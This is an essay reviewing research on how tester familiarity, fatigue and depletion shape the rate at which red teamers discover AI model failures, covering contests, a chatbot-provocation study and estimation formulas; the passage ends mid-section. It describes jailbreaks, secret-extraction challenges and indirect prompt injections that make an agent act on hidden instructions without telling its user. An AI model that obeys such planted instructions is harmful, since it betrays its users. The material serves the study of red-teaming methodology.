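# How tester familiarity and fatigue change the discovery rate of AI model failures

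## What is the discovery rate, and why does it fall even when testers do not change?

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make an AI model behave in ways its developer wants to prevent. Developers and outside researchers use it to find a model's failures before its users do, and the people who do this work are called testers. Testers may work on one model for hours, days or several rounds (periods of testing between which the developer may change the model), and the number of new failures they report per hour tends to drop over that time. Fatigue and habit may contribute, but the number would drop even if the testers stayed the same, because they find the easy failures first and can discover each failure only once. Any claim about the effect of familiarity or fatigue therefore needs an estimate of this ordinary drop as a baseline.

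### Testers, attempts and judges

In computer security a red team breaks into networks, but in AI the phrase now mostly refers to prompting. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that most people at that year's DEF CON hacking conference took it to mean testing a language model through the text they send it. The testers may be the developer's own staff, hired experts or members of the public. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), internal teams set the first priorities from what they know of the model, and outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity or regional politics then refine or widen them. Each tester gets access to some version of the model, with or without its safeguards, along with instructions and a format for writing up results.

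In each attempt, the tester types a request, reads the answer, judges whether the model should have produced it, and then rewords the request or tries something else. Language models generate text partly at random, so a careful tester repeats the same request, which may produce a bad answer once and a harmless one the next time.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at DEF CON 2024 where 495 people spent two days testing OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports of flaws. As CSET noted, there is no standard definition of a flaw, so the organisers defined it as behaviour that contradicted the model's published documentation. One participant, a policy researcher, read that documentation as a promise to support all common uses and asked OLMo for legal advice. OLMo readily gave it, and some of it was wrong or made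 up. The judges agreed that this was a flaw and rewrote the documentation to exclude legal advice.

Those judges came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation. For each report, they asked whether the flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it violated the documentation. Some cases had no clear answer, because the same reply can be harmful or harmless depending on what the user wants it for, and some content is banned in one country but celebrated in another. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the tester had shown only one instance of a kind of failure that the developers already knew about.

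A count of failures thus depends on the judge's standards as well as on the tester. At the end of the first day, the DEF CON panel stopped paying for single examples of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful intent to get past a model's safeguards. The number of accepted reports per hour could well fall at that point for reasons unrelated to the testers' skill or fatigue.

### Success rate and discovery rate

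The discovery rate is the number of new failure types found per tester-hour. A failure type is a group of failures that the judges treat as the same problem. The success rate is the share of attempts that produce any failure, new or already known. The two rates can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts in the first hour. Four of them produce failures, of three different types, one of which is a way of rewording a request that gets past the model's refusals. In the second hour the tester applies that rewording to 20 different requests, and 18 of them work. The success rate rises from 20% to 90%, but the discovery rate falls from three types an hour to zero, because all 18 failures come from a weakness the tester had already found.

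Something similar happened at DEF CON. Partway through the first day, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt, alongside a $500 bounty for showing that the model failed systematically. The small bounty kept people interested, but McGregor and colleagues write that it also "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that testers could mass-produce, so the panel stopped offering it for jailbreaks. Repeated reports of the same weakness show how reliably a trick works, but they give the developer little new to fix.

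The 18 failures count as one type only because of how the judges define a type. OpenAI distinguishes between an issue (such as hate speech), an example of it and the attack that produces it. If a tester uses one attack to produce five issues, judges who sort by attack will count one type, while judges who sort by issue will count five.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of failure types depends on how failures are identified and grouped. The experiment used 4,961 recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote code for real users. An earlier automated rating had marked 993 of these as unsuccessful. A newer language model searched those 993 for the main failure in each, found one in 738, and reclassified the rest as successes. Grouping the failure descriptions by similarity of meaning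 gave 538 types, while asking a language model to group failures that the same fix would prevent gave 451. When the newer model could list several failures per session, the number of types rose to 1,473, partly because there were more failures to sort.

The more finely a rule divides failures into types, the more slowly the discovery rate falls. If every failure is its own type, every success is a discovery and the supply of new types may never run out. Discovery ends with the first failure if all failures count as one type. Every practical rule lies between these extremes. Two testers, or two hours of one tester's work, can be compared only if the same rule applies to both. The "same fix" test is a sensible choice for red teaming because it ties the count to the developer's work, but the fixes must be specific enough to build, since a fix as vague as "be more careful" would put every failure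 in one type.

### The discovery formula

Now let the rule stay fixed, and let the tester stay exactly the same from hour to hour. Each failure type has some chance *p* of turning up in an hour of that tester's work. The chance of missing it for *n* hours in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of having found it at least once by then is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Adding this up over all the types gives the expected number found after *n* tester-hours:

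Expected types found = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

The expected number of new types in the *n*th hour is Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), because a type is new in that hour only if the tester finds it then and missed it in every earlier hour. Since 1 − *p* is below one for any type that can turn up, every term shrinks as *n* grows, so the discovery rate must fall. This decline, which occurs because the easily found types have already been found, is called depletion.

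An invented model with 100 failure types gives a sense of the size. Ten of them are easy, with an hourly chance of 0.30 each. Twenty are middling, at 0.05, and the remaining 70 are hard, at 0.005. In the first hour the tester can expect 10 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.05 + 70 × 0.005 = 4.35 new types. The later hours look like this (rounding makes some rows add up slightly wrong):

| Hour | New easy types | New middling types | New hard types | All new types |
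|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 1.88 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| 21 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 51 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

By the eleventh hour, the discovery rate has fallen by more than three quarters, even though the tester has not tired. The tester still encounters 4.35 failure types an hour on average, just as at the start, but has already found about 3.3 of them. After ten hours, the tester is expected to have found only 21 of the 100 types, including nearly all of the easy ones but only three or four of the hard ones. The discovery rate drops steeply as the easy types run out, then levels off as the tester keeps finding hard types at a slow, almost constant rate for dozens of hours.

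People who evaluate software interfaces met the same arithmetic much earlier. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, collected 11 studies in which either test users or expert evaluators had looked for flaws in an interface, and fitted to them the formula

Found(*i*) = *N*(1 − (1 − λ)^*i*)

Here *i* is the number of users or evaluators, *N* the total number of problems, and λ the chance that one person finds the average problem. This formula is the sum above when every *p* is equal, with people in place of hours. The mean λ across the studies was 0.31, a figure that later contributed to a long argument about how many evaluators are enough.

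Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others. They still used one rate for all of them, reasoning that independent Poisson processes (events that occur at random at a steady average rate) add up to another Poisson process. This holds for total sightings, including repeats, but not for first sightings, because each problem has only one first sighting and the easy problems have theirs early. The simplified formula still fitted their curves very closely, but fitting a curve within the range of the data is a much easier test than predicting beyond it.

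The invented model makes the error visible. For the case of only two observations, Nielsen and Landauer give a shortcut: λ = 2 − Found(2)/Found(1), and *N* = Found(1)/λ. The expected totals after one and two hours are 4.35 and 7.75, which gives a λ of about 0.22 and an *N* of about 20. There are 100 types, and the tester will pass 20 by the ninth hour. Bad luck plays no part here, since the calculation uses exact expected values. The equal-chance assumption alone turns a rapid early fall into a promise that the work is nearly done. (Nielsen and Landauer do warn that estimates from two or three people are unreliable, on the separate ground that they vary so much.)

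The user test with the most recorded problems shows a similar pattern. Fifteen people tried an office software package and encountered 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. The fitted formula estimates a total of 166 problems and implies that a sixteenth user would have found about three new ones. A method that uses the 76 one-person problems, and doesn't assume that every problem is equally likely to be found, suggests about five.

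### Estimating what is left

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 200 attempts have turned up 12 types of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type is 12/200, or 6%, regardless of how many types have turned up more than once.

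The number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations, estimates the chance that the next observation will be a new type. A type with chance *p* turns up exactly once in *n* observations with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Dividing by *n* and adding over all types gives Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), which is the chance that the *n*th observation was new. On average, the estimate is therefore right for the *n*th observation and a little too high for the next one, whatever the individual chances are. In the invented model, each hour can bring several types, so the method gives an expected number of new types instead of a chance. About 10.9 types are expected to turn up in exactly one of the first ten hours. Dividing by ten gives 1.09, against a true expectation of 1.02 for hour 11.

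The underlying problem comes from natural history. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, recalls that Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya in the early 1940s, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip. Eriksson stresses that this differs from asking how many species exist. Similarly, testers can often estimate from their data whether another day of work would be worthwhile, which depends on the next stretch of the discovery curve. They often cannot estimate how many failures a model has in all, because that depends on the far end of the curve.

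*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing by treating a program's behaviours as species and each test input as a captured animal. The inputs came from a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see what breaks. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on an image-decoding library and counted each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the expected wait for a new path had grown to 15 minutes.

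The fuzzer's discovery rate fell roughly ninefold in half a day, and Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe the drop as continuous for as long as a fuzzer runs. Because a fuzzer is a machine, this shows that the discovery rate can fall steeply without fatigue. However, the fuzzer was finding code paths rather than AI failures, and no human tester makes a million attempts.

Böhme's run also shows that the time since the last find is a poor guide to the discovery rate. The last new path was 18 minutes old at 12 hours and 31 seconds old at 24 hours, which would have suggested that discovery was speeding up. The total number of paths was harder to estimate than the rate. At 24 hours, Böhme estimated that AFL had found about 98% of all the paths it could ever reach, which implies a total of about 5,200, but by the end of the week it had found 5,392.

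For a group of human testers, the estimate is meaningful only if duplicate reports are kept. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a list with one entry per bug will not work, because every bug then looks as if it was seen only once. They also insist on specifying whose next observation is being estimated. Reports from ordinary users can be used to estimate what the next user will encounter, while reports from red teamers can be used to estimate what the next red-teaming attempt will find. Red teamers do not behave like users. At DEF CON, for example, the vast majority of the reports concerned the model's content filter.

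Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 0.293 and the mean true value 0.277, but the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of runs. An organiser who checks the estimate every hour and stops the first time it looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. Li and colleagues built a bound that remains valid under such repeated checking. It works like a series of bets, one after each session, that the chance of a new failure type is below some threshold. The stake grows a little with every session that finds nothing new and shrinks sharply with every one that does. Once it has grown twentyfold, the organiser can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below the threshold. In simulations that drew repeatedly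 on the coding sessions, the true chance of a new failure type started near 15% and fell slowly. The bound, which stays above the true chance in most runs, took about 3,000 sessions on average to drop below 10%. Depletion can be very slow when there are hundreds of failure types that each occur only once or twice.

All of this assumes that the chance of seeing each type of failure stays the same as observations accumulate, and that one observation does not influence the next. Human testers constantly violate these assumptions.

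When testers learn, the estimate based on one-off finds becomes too low. A tester who has understood something about a model is more likely to find types of failure that were nearly out of reach before, but the old record of one-off finds comes from before that insight. There is good evidence for this from fuzzers, many of which also adapt by keeping the inputs that reached new code and building the next ones from them. Böhme judged in 2018 that the resulting error was tolerable and shrank over time. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the chance of new finds in such fuzzers, and that an engineer who trusted them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the safety level the estimates indicated. Nobody has measured the size of this error for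 people testing AI models, but its direction should be the same.

Copying distorts the estimate faster. Suppose 100 attempts have produced 20 types seen once each, which gives an estimate of 20%. The testers then share notes and reproduce each of the 20 failures once. There are now 120 attempts and no types seen exactly once, so the estimate falls to zero, although the model has not changed. Eriksson mentions the same problem in a survey of tropical fish, where divers worked in groups and several may have reported the same fish. One remedy, following Eriksson's reasoning about butterflies, is to treat larger units as the independent observations, such as days of trapping instead of single specimens. For red teaming, that would mean counting how many testers or separate teams found each type, instead of how many attempts did.

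Fatigue can bias an estimate of the discovery rate in either direction. Data from a tester's fresh hours overstate what the same person will find when tired. Data from tired hours, with many repeats and unnoticed failures, understate what a rested tester would find. Either estimate may describe the recent testing quite well, but neither describes the model accurately.

### Four causes of one curve

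Four things can therefore combine to change the discovery rate. Depletion always lowers it. Learning raises it, either through familiarity, which is what a tester has learned about a particular model by working with it, or through task practice, which is general testing skill that carries over to the next model. Fatigue, a decline that comes from time spent working and that rest can reverse, lowers it. Self-selection, the tendency of more successful testers to stay longer, raises the average rate among those who remain.

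The chance of finding a failure depends on the person as well as the product. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, three groups evaluated the same telephone banking system. The fitted λ was 0.21 for people without special training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of system. These were different people, so the figures show that people with more knowledge found more problems, but not that anyone improved on the job. If the tester in the invented model did improve, so that every *p* had doubled by hour 11, the expected number of new types in that hour would be 2.03 instead of 1.02. That is still less than half of the 4.35 expected in the first hour, so a supervisor who saw only the curve would think the tester was getting worse.

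Self-selection can create the opposite illusion, a rising average when no tester has improved. Suppose five testers each find four new types an hour and five others each find one, ignoring depletion. The average in the first hour is 2.5. If the weaker five then leave, the average in the second hour is 4. Several of these causes affected one security engineer at the DEF CON event. The engineer began with single jailbreaks, complained when the panel rejected them, earned some $50 bounties, talked repeatedly with the judges, and went on to produce systematic demonstrations that brought total winnings to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would not have continued without the early payouts and the later, stricter standard. The improvement looks real, but part of it was learning what the judges wanted. A tester with worse luck on the first day might have left, removing a flat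 learning curve from the data.

Comparing fresh and familiar testers who work on the same version of the model at the same time can separate these causes, which one tester's curve cannot do. Suppose a newcomer with the same abilities joins the original tester in hour 11 of the invented example. The newcomer is expected to find 4.35 types, all of which count as new on a personal list, so the newcomer seems far more productive. But only 1.02 of them are new to the team's list, exactly the number expected from the original tester. Because both testers face the same depletion, any difference in how many types they add to the team's list must come from the testers themselves. If the familiar tester finds 1.5 new types on average and newcomers find one, knowing the model helps. If the familiar tester finds only 0.6, fatigue or habit lowers the discovery rate more than knowing the model raises it.

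The newcomers in this comparison should have as much general testing experience as the other testers, or the effect of task practice will be mistaken for that of familiarity with the model. Researchers should randomly assign testers to start early or late and keep the results of those who quit in the average, since otherwise self-selection will again bias the comparison. They also need many pairs of testers, because people differ in which failures they find easily, and a newcomer may find new types for that reason alone. Measuring the effect of fatigue requires an additional group, made up of testers who know the model well but have had a night's sleep.

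## Do testers get better at breaking a model as they get to know it?

The best evidence that testers improve comes from chatbots that newer models surpassed long ago. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) analysed 5,784 conversations in which paid online workers tried to provoke a chatbot into an offensive reply. The workers succeeded more often as each conversation went on, and they also improved slowly from one conversation to the next. It is harder to tell whether they were getting to know the bot, because a conversation changes the bot's replies as well as the tester's knowledge.

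### The 2020 chatbot study

Each task was one conversation with one of ten chatbots, most of them variants of Facebook's BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The worker wrote first, and they took turns until they had written 14 messages. The instructions asked workers to chat naturally while trying to get an unsafe reply from the bot. Workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people later checked the labels. Unsafe replies were much more common from some bots than from others, making up about 10% of replies from a bot with a separate safety filter and 90% from one that the researchers had set to a hostile style.

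To separate the influences on success, Xu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. It treats the logarithm of the odds of an unsafe reply as a sum of contributions, where the odds are the chance that the reply is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe. A coefficient of 0.14 therefore multiplies the odds by *e*^0.14, or about 1.15, for each step. The regression took account of which bot the worker faced, and it gave these coefficients for the other influences:

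| Influence | Unsafe reply (later raters' verdict) | Unsafe reply (worker's own verdict) | Unsafe message from the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each further utterance in the conversation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Each task the worker had accepted so far | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Each task the worker eventually completed | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Revised instructions | 0.19 | 0.70 | −0.36 |

All of these are statistically significant except the 0.01. However, an ordinary logistic regression treats every reply as independent, and replies from the same worker or conversation tend to be similar, so the significance levels probably understate the uncertainty.

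Based on the raters' verdicts, ten more utterances (five from each side) multiply the odds of an unsafe reply by *e*^1.4, or about 4.1. Ten more tasks multiply them by *e*^0.4, or about 1.5. If the chance of an unsafe reply starts at 10%, ten more utterances raise it to 31% and ten more tasks raise it to 14%. The slope within conversations is the same whether raters or workers judge the replies, so it doesn't come from workers judging more harshly as a conversation goes on.

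The coefficient for tasks eventually completed captures self-selection. According to the regression, the odds of getting an unsafe reply are 6.7 times as high for a worker on the last of twenty tasks as for a worker doing the only task they will ever do. Improvement over 19 tasks accounts for a factor of *e*^(19 × 0.04), about 2.1. The other factor, *e*^(19 × 0.06) or about 3.1, reflects that workers who went on to do many tasks were more successful from the start. Simply comparing newcomers with veterans would make the whole difference look like learning.

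Xu and colleagues checked this by looking only at each worker's first task, when nobody had any practice. Workers who went on to do more tasks already got more unsafe replies on that first task, with a coefficient of 0.1 per task eventually completed. (This figure is reported to one decimal place, so it is compatible with the 0.06 in the full regression.) Xu and colleagues think that early success encouraged people to continue, but the pattern would look the same if some people were good at the task from the outset and also enjoyed it. The cause hardly matters to an organiser who wants as many unsafe replies as possible, and they recommend letting workers repeat the task, partly because the weaker ones tend to leave.

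The control for self-selection assumes that each additional task a worker eventually completes goes with the same increase in log-odds. If the real relationship has another shape, the estimate of how much each worker improved could include some of the difference between workers.

The improvement across tasks was modest, even if taken at face value. Partway through the project, the researchers changed the instructions to advise workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using profanity. This multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.2, roughly as much as five tasks of practice. When workers judged their own success, the new instructions appeared to double the odds, so a study that relied on those judgments would have greatly overstated the advice's effect.

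### Learning about the bot or changing the conversation?

Because the bot was reassigned for each task, Xu and colleagues attribute the rise within conversations to workers discovering that bot's weaknesses, and the rise across tasks to better general technique. On this reading, 0.14 measures familiarity with the bot and 0.04 measures practice at the task. The two overlap somewhat because there were only ten bots, so anyone who did eleven tasks must have met at least one bot twice.

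A more serious problem is that a chatbot generates each reply from the messages before it, so its input changes as the conversation goes on. Xu and colleagues observed that their models often copied what the user had written. Offensive messages drew offensive replies about a third of the time, compared with 12.9% for safe messages. The workers also wrote more offensive messages later in the conversation (last column of the table). The bots might therefore have given more offensive replies over time even if the workers had learned nothing about them.

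A rough calculation suggests that the growing share of offensive messages explains only a small part of the rise. From the regression's baseline, the share of workers' messages that were unsafe would rise from about 41% to 67% over ten utterances. If the bots had kept giving unsafe replies to safe and unsafe messages at the average rate for each, the share of unsafe replies would have risen from about 21% to 27%. The odds of an unsafe reply would then have risen by a factor of 1.3, far less than 4.1.

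However, this counts only whether the latest message was offensive, not how offensive it was or what came before it. Once a bot has agreed with a mildly prejudiced remark, that agreement becomes part of the text it uses to generate its next reply. BlenderBot was trained on contexts of at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so any such effect probably came from the last few messages rather than the whole conversation. The instruction to chat naturally also matters, because conversations tend to open with small talk, such as asking how someone's day is going, which gives the bot little opportunity to say something offensive.

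A new conversation with the same bot would help to separate these explanations, because the worker would remember the previous conversation but the bot would not. Early success in the new conversation would suggest that the worker had learned about the bot, while a return to the original success rate would mean the earlier rise probably came from the conversation itself. Some workers must have talked to the same bot more than once, but the regression does not separate those repeat conversations from the rest.

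The regression also measures the success rate, not the discovery rate. A worker who found one topic that always made the bot say something offensive, and stayed on it, would produce the same pattern that Xu and colleagues found.

### Four sessions with an unchanged model

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) described their own attempts to fool a model that answered questions by selecting text from a short passage. The model stayed the same throughout, so changes in the model could not affect their success rate, and each question stood alone rather than forming part of a conversation. They wrote 100 questions, 49 in sessions with a single annotator and the rest in groups of two or three.

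In the four solo sessions, the share of questions that fooled the model was 0, 0.44, 0.50 and 0.61, which looks like a learning curve. The sessions with two people (0.57, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.62) and two sessions with all three (0.50 and 0.33) don't show that pattern.

The solo curve is based on only 43 questions, 21 of which fooled the model. Romero Diaz and colleagues had excluded questions that the testing platform scored wrongly. These totals imply that the first session had only three to five questions. A tester with an even chance of fooling the model on each question would fail on all of them between 3% and 13% of the time. The later rise from 0.44 to 0.61 is even less convincing. If the second session had nine questions, which fits the totals, one more success would have raised its share to 0.56.

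The questions also varied in difficulty. The platform chose passages at random, and all four questions about science fooled the model, compared with only 8 of 23 about sport. The annotators could also skip any passage that looked hopeless, and they did not record how many they skipped. If they became quicker to skip, their results would improve even if their questions did not. The groups' members changed from session to session, which would obscure any trend in the groups' results. Romero Diaz and colleagues say the sample is too small for strong conclusions. Eric Wallace and colleagues found that the rate at which annotators fooled an unchanged model stayed constant.

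The share of successful questions is also a poor measure of productivity. The pairs fooled the model with a larger share of their questions than the solo annotators did, but each success took about 46 minutes of combined working time, compared with 26 minutes for someone working alone. The pairs spent much of the time debating which questions to submit. If testers become more selective with experience, their success rate per attempt can rise even as they produce fewer successful questions per hour.

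The annotators' descriptions of their methods are more informative than the ratios. While working with the model, they noticed that it tended to give short answers, even when a short answer left out something essential. They then began asking for a "full" location or description, which the model often failed to give. This is a clear case of familiarity helping testers break a model, though every question of this kind exposes the same weakness.

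### What testers do with their knowledge

Research on ordinary software gives a better idea of how knowing a system could help testers. In exploratory testing, people invent tests as they go and use each result to decide what to try next, much as red teamers do. For *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2012) filmed eight professionals doing this kind of testing in four organisations. The testers thought aloud during 12 sessions and found 88 distinct failures.

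Itkonen and colleagues sorted the 88 failures by the kind of knowledge that mattered most in recognising them. For 20 failures, this was knowledge of the field in which people used the software, such as structural engineering. The other 68 depended mainly on knowledge of the system itself or of software in general. The researchers acknowledge that these categories overlap, because almost every test requires some knowledge of both the system and its field.

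Testers used what they knew both to decide what to test and to judge the results. To choose tests, they might imitate a task that real users perform or probe an area that had caused trouble for customers before. When judging results, one tester noticed that a nested list collapsed whenever the user changed the sorting order. The tester knew that users would lose their place and that mistakes in this data were expensive to fix, though someone who didn't know the work might have thought the collapse a minor annoyance. Another tester found that a copy function left out the longest field, which users most wanted to copy.

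Red-teaming studies mostly count successful attacks, which draws attention to how testers choose what to try. Recognising a failure matters just as much when it is not obvious. A tester who asks a model for legal advice needs to know some law, or look it up, to notice that the answer is wrong. Time spent with the model will not supply that knowledge, but it can teach the tester what the model normally does, so that an unusual answer stands out and seems worth following up.

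Testers may have plenty of room to improve at recognising failures. Itkonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Basili and Selby in which software testers recognised only 70% of the failures they could have observed. A tester who went from recognising 70% to 90% would report more failures without getting any better at provoking them. Itkonen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people looked for errors in spreadsheets. Accounting experts and spreadsheet experts both did better than novices, but people with both kinds of expertise did far better than either group. If this carries over to AI, someone who knows both medicine and the model should find medical failures that neither a doctor nor an experienced red teamer would find alone.

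Itkonen and colleagues also describe a study by Poon and colleagues in which experienced testers overlooked fewer kinds of test than beginners did, but made certain mistakes more often. Their own field study cannot show how much knowledge helps, because it had no comparison group and included only people whose managers considered them good testers. These testers averaged 5.3 years in their field and seven years in software. Because their knowledge took years to acquire, the study provides little evidence about whether a red teamer knows a model appreciably better after ten hours than after one.

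### Quick successes and early departures

Contests offer far more data, but the players who stay are seldom typical of those who started. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Players faced 11 challenges, most of which required them to extract information that an AI application was supposed to protect. The median time from opening a first challenge to a first success was about 19 minutes. Of the 217 players who solved anything, 158 did so within an hour of starting, and 11 took more than a day. Measured from the start of the contest, the median was 13.6 hours, mainly because people began playing at different times.

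These medians exclude everyone who never succeeded. Of the 504 people who registered, 287 solved nothing, though some of them may never have tried. Including those who tried and gave up would make the typical time to a first success longer. The 19 minutes also mostly reflect how easy the first target was, since 98% of active players solved the introductory challenge. Familiarity can't help much with a target that newcomers can break in minutes.

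Players who solved at least ten challenges did better on the final and hardest one, which may reflect practice, ability or both. All 124 of these players attempted it, and 73 succeeded. Of the other 93 active players, 46 attempted it and one succeeded. More able players would solve more challenges, including the last one, even if nobody learned anything during the contest. The comparison is also slightly circular, because the final challenge counts towards the ten. Seventy-two players solved all 11 challenges, but Bozdemir and colleagues have no data on how well they would have done on the final challenge had they tried it first.

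Dropout is an even bigger problem on Crucible, a public site where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, examined 400 days of its records, covering 1,674 users and 30 challenges that involved language models. Of these users, 41.1% never solved a challenge. The median user made 18 attempts, but the mean was 128, and one user made 37,698. A graph of average success by attempt number would therefore lose about half its users by the nineteenth attempt, and after a few hundred attempts it would cover only a small, unusual minority.

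Mulla and colleagues report that only about 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. They conclude that persistence often leads to success. They may well be right, but persistence would help even if users learned nothing. Someone with a constant 2% chance of success on each attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts and a 64% chance in 50. To show learning, a study would have to find that the same person's chance of success on each attempt rises as they work on the same challenge.

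The times on Crucible need similar care, because timing stops when a user succeeds but otherwise runs until they give up. Users spent a median of 22 minutes on challenges they solved and 42 minutes on those they did not. Mulla and colleagues take this as a sign that successful users found a good strategy sooner. But the 42 minutes show how long people were willing to try, not how long they would have needed, if they could have succeeded at all.

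### Why the 2026 data do not settle the question

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a code file, and tried to make the agent act on them without revealing this to its user. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts against 13 models. For each model, the success rate stayed about the same as attempts accumulated, which seems to suggest that nobody improved.

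But the curves combine everyone's attempts on a model in chronological order, so they do not follow any one person over time. Participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and the organisers introduced the scenarios in waves. Even if people steadily improved, the curve could still be a straight line if they moved on to harder scenarios or if beginners kept joining. The curves also mostly reflect the 50 most active participants, who made about 88% of the attempts, an average of nearly 4,800 each. The other 414 averaged about 80.

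No group of 50 contest participants had much more than 88% of the successes, so the people who made the most attempts cannot have succeeded noticeably more often per attempt than everyone else. In the 2020 study, by contrast, the workers who stayed longest were better from the start. The contest's heaviest users may have been better too, but if they spent most of their attempts on the hardest models, their overall success rate would not show it.

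For a few models, the curve became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants were reusing approaches that had worked. One participant used a single template, with minimal changes, for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. This person had clearly learned something. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so all 63 attacks count as successes, but judges who sort failures by attack would count them as one type.

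Testers may also learn more slowly when they rarely succeed, because they have far fewer examples from which to work out what made the difference. In the 2020 study, 29% of the standard BlenderBot's replies were unsafe, so a worker could expect to see about two unsafe replies per conversation. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, failed in about 1 of every 200 attempts. Testers can learn something from refusals too, but there is no good reason to assume that the rates of improvement from 2020 apply to today's models.

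An earlier contest gives a small hint that general practice carries over from one model to another. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn that the success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the organisers added that model late. By then, participants had spent weeks attacking other models and had built up methods to try. If this helped them against o3, the benefit came from practice at the task, not familiarity with the model, since o3 was new to the contest. The warning concerns only one model's success rate, and the organisers did not compare experienced participants with newcomers.

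Two smaller studies from 2026 have other limitations that keep them from showing whether testers improve. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, 20 people tested a model for up to 45 minutes and made an average of 4.1 attempts each, too few to measure anyone's improvement. In *Render Before Reading*, seven experts worked for a total of 144 hours, or about 21 hours each, which is long enough for a learning curve to appear. They made 2,894 attempts, of which 386 succeeded. They averaged about 20 attempts and 2.7 successes an hour, but these averages don't show whether the experts sped up or slowed down over time.

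*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) does not establish whether people get better at fooling a classifier with practice. People had up to ten attempts to reword a statement so that the classifier would change its verdict on whether the statement was truthful or deceptive. The classifier's confidence in its original verdict fell with each attempt, as it would if people were learning from the feedback. But this analysis includes only attacks that eventually succeeded, which leaves out people whose rewording made no progress or made things worse. Because a successful attack must end with lower confidence in the original verdict, some decline would have appeared even if nobody had learned anything.

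*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises with human testers, which lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. It also reports an experiment that varied the instructions given to automated testers, so the results cannot show what people learn from spending time with a model. A brief search found no experiment that randomly gave some people more exposure to a particular model than others.

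Such an experiment would need only a small change to the 2020 set-up. After each worker's first task, the researchers could randomly assign the worker to talk next with the same bot or a different one. Both groups would have had equal practice and would start with an empty conversation, so greater success with the same bot would suggest that familiarity helps. Counting new failure types as well as unsafe replies would show whether familiarity helps testers find new kinds of failure or only more examples of the same one.

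## Does familiarity narrow the failures that testers look for?

Laboratory experiments show that practising one method can make people slow to notice a better one, so testers who know a model well may search a narrower range of failures. There is no direct evidence of this from AI models. Testers do repeat approaches that work, but often for a good reason, such as earning as much for a repeat as for a new find. When researchers paid testers for novelty in two 2025 experiments, the model's replies were less harmful and hardly more varied.

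### When repeating pays

Suppose a tester makes 15 attempts an hour and has a familiar approach that works 80% of the time. The judges have already seen most of the failures it produces, so only 1 attempt in 100 gives a new failure type. Unfamiliar approaches work only 5% of the time, but each success is a new type. On average, an hour with the familiar approach then gives 12 successes and 0.15 new types, while an hour with unfamiliar approaches gives 0.75 successes, all of them new types. The tester therefore finds new types five times as fast with unfamiliar approaches.

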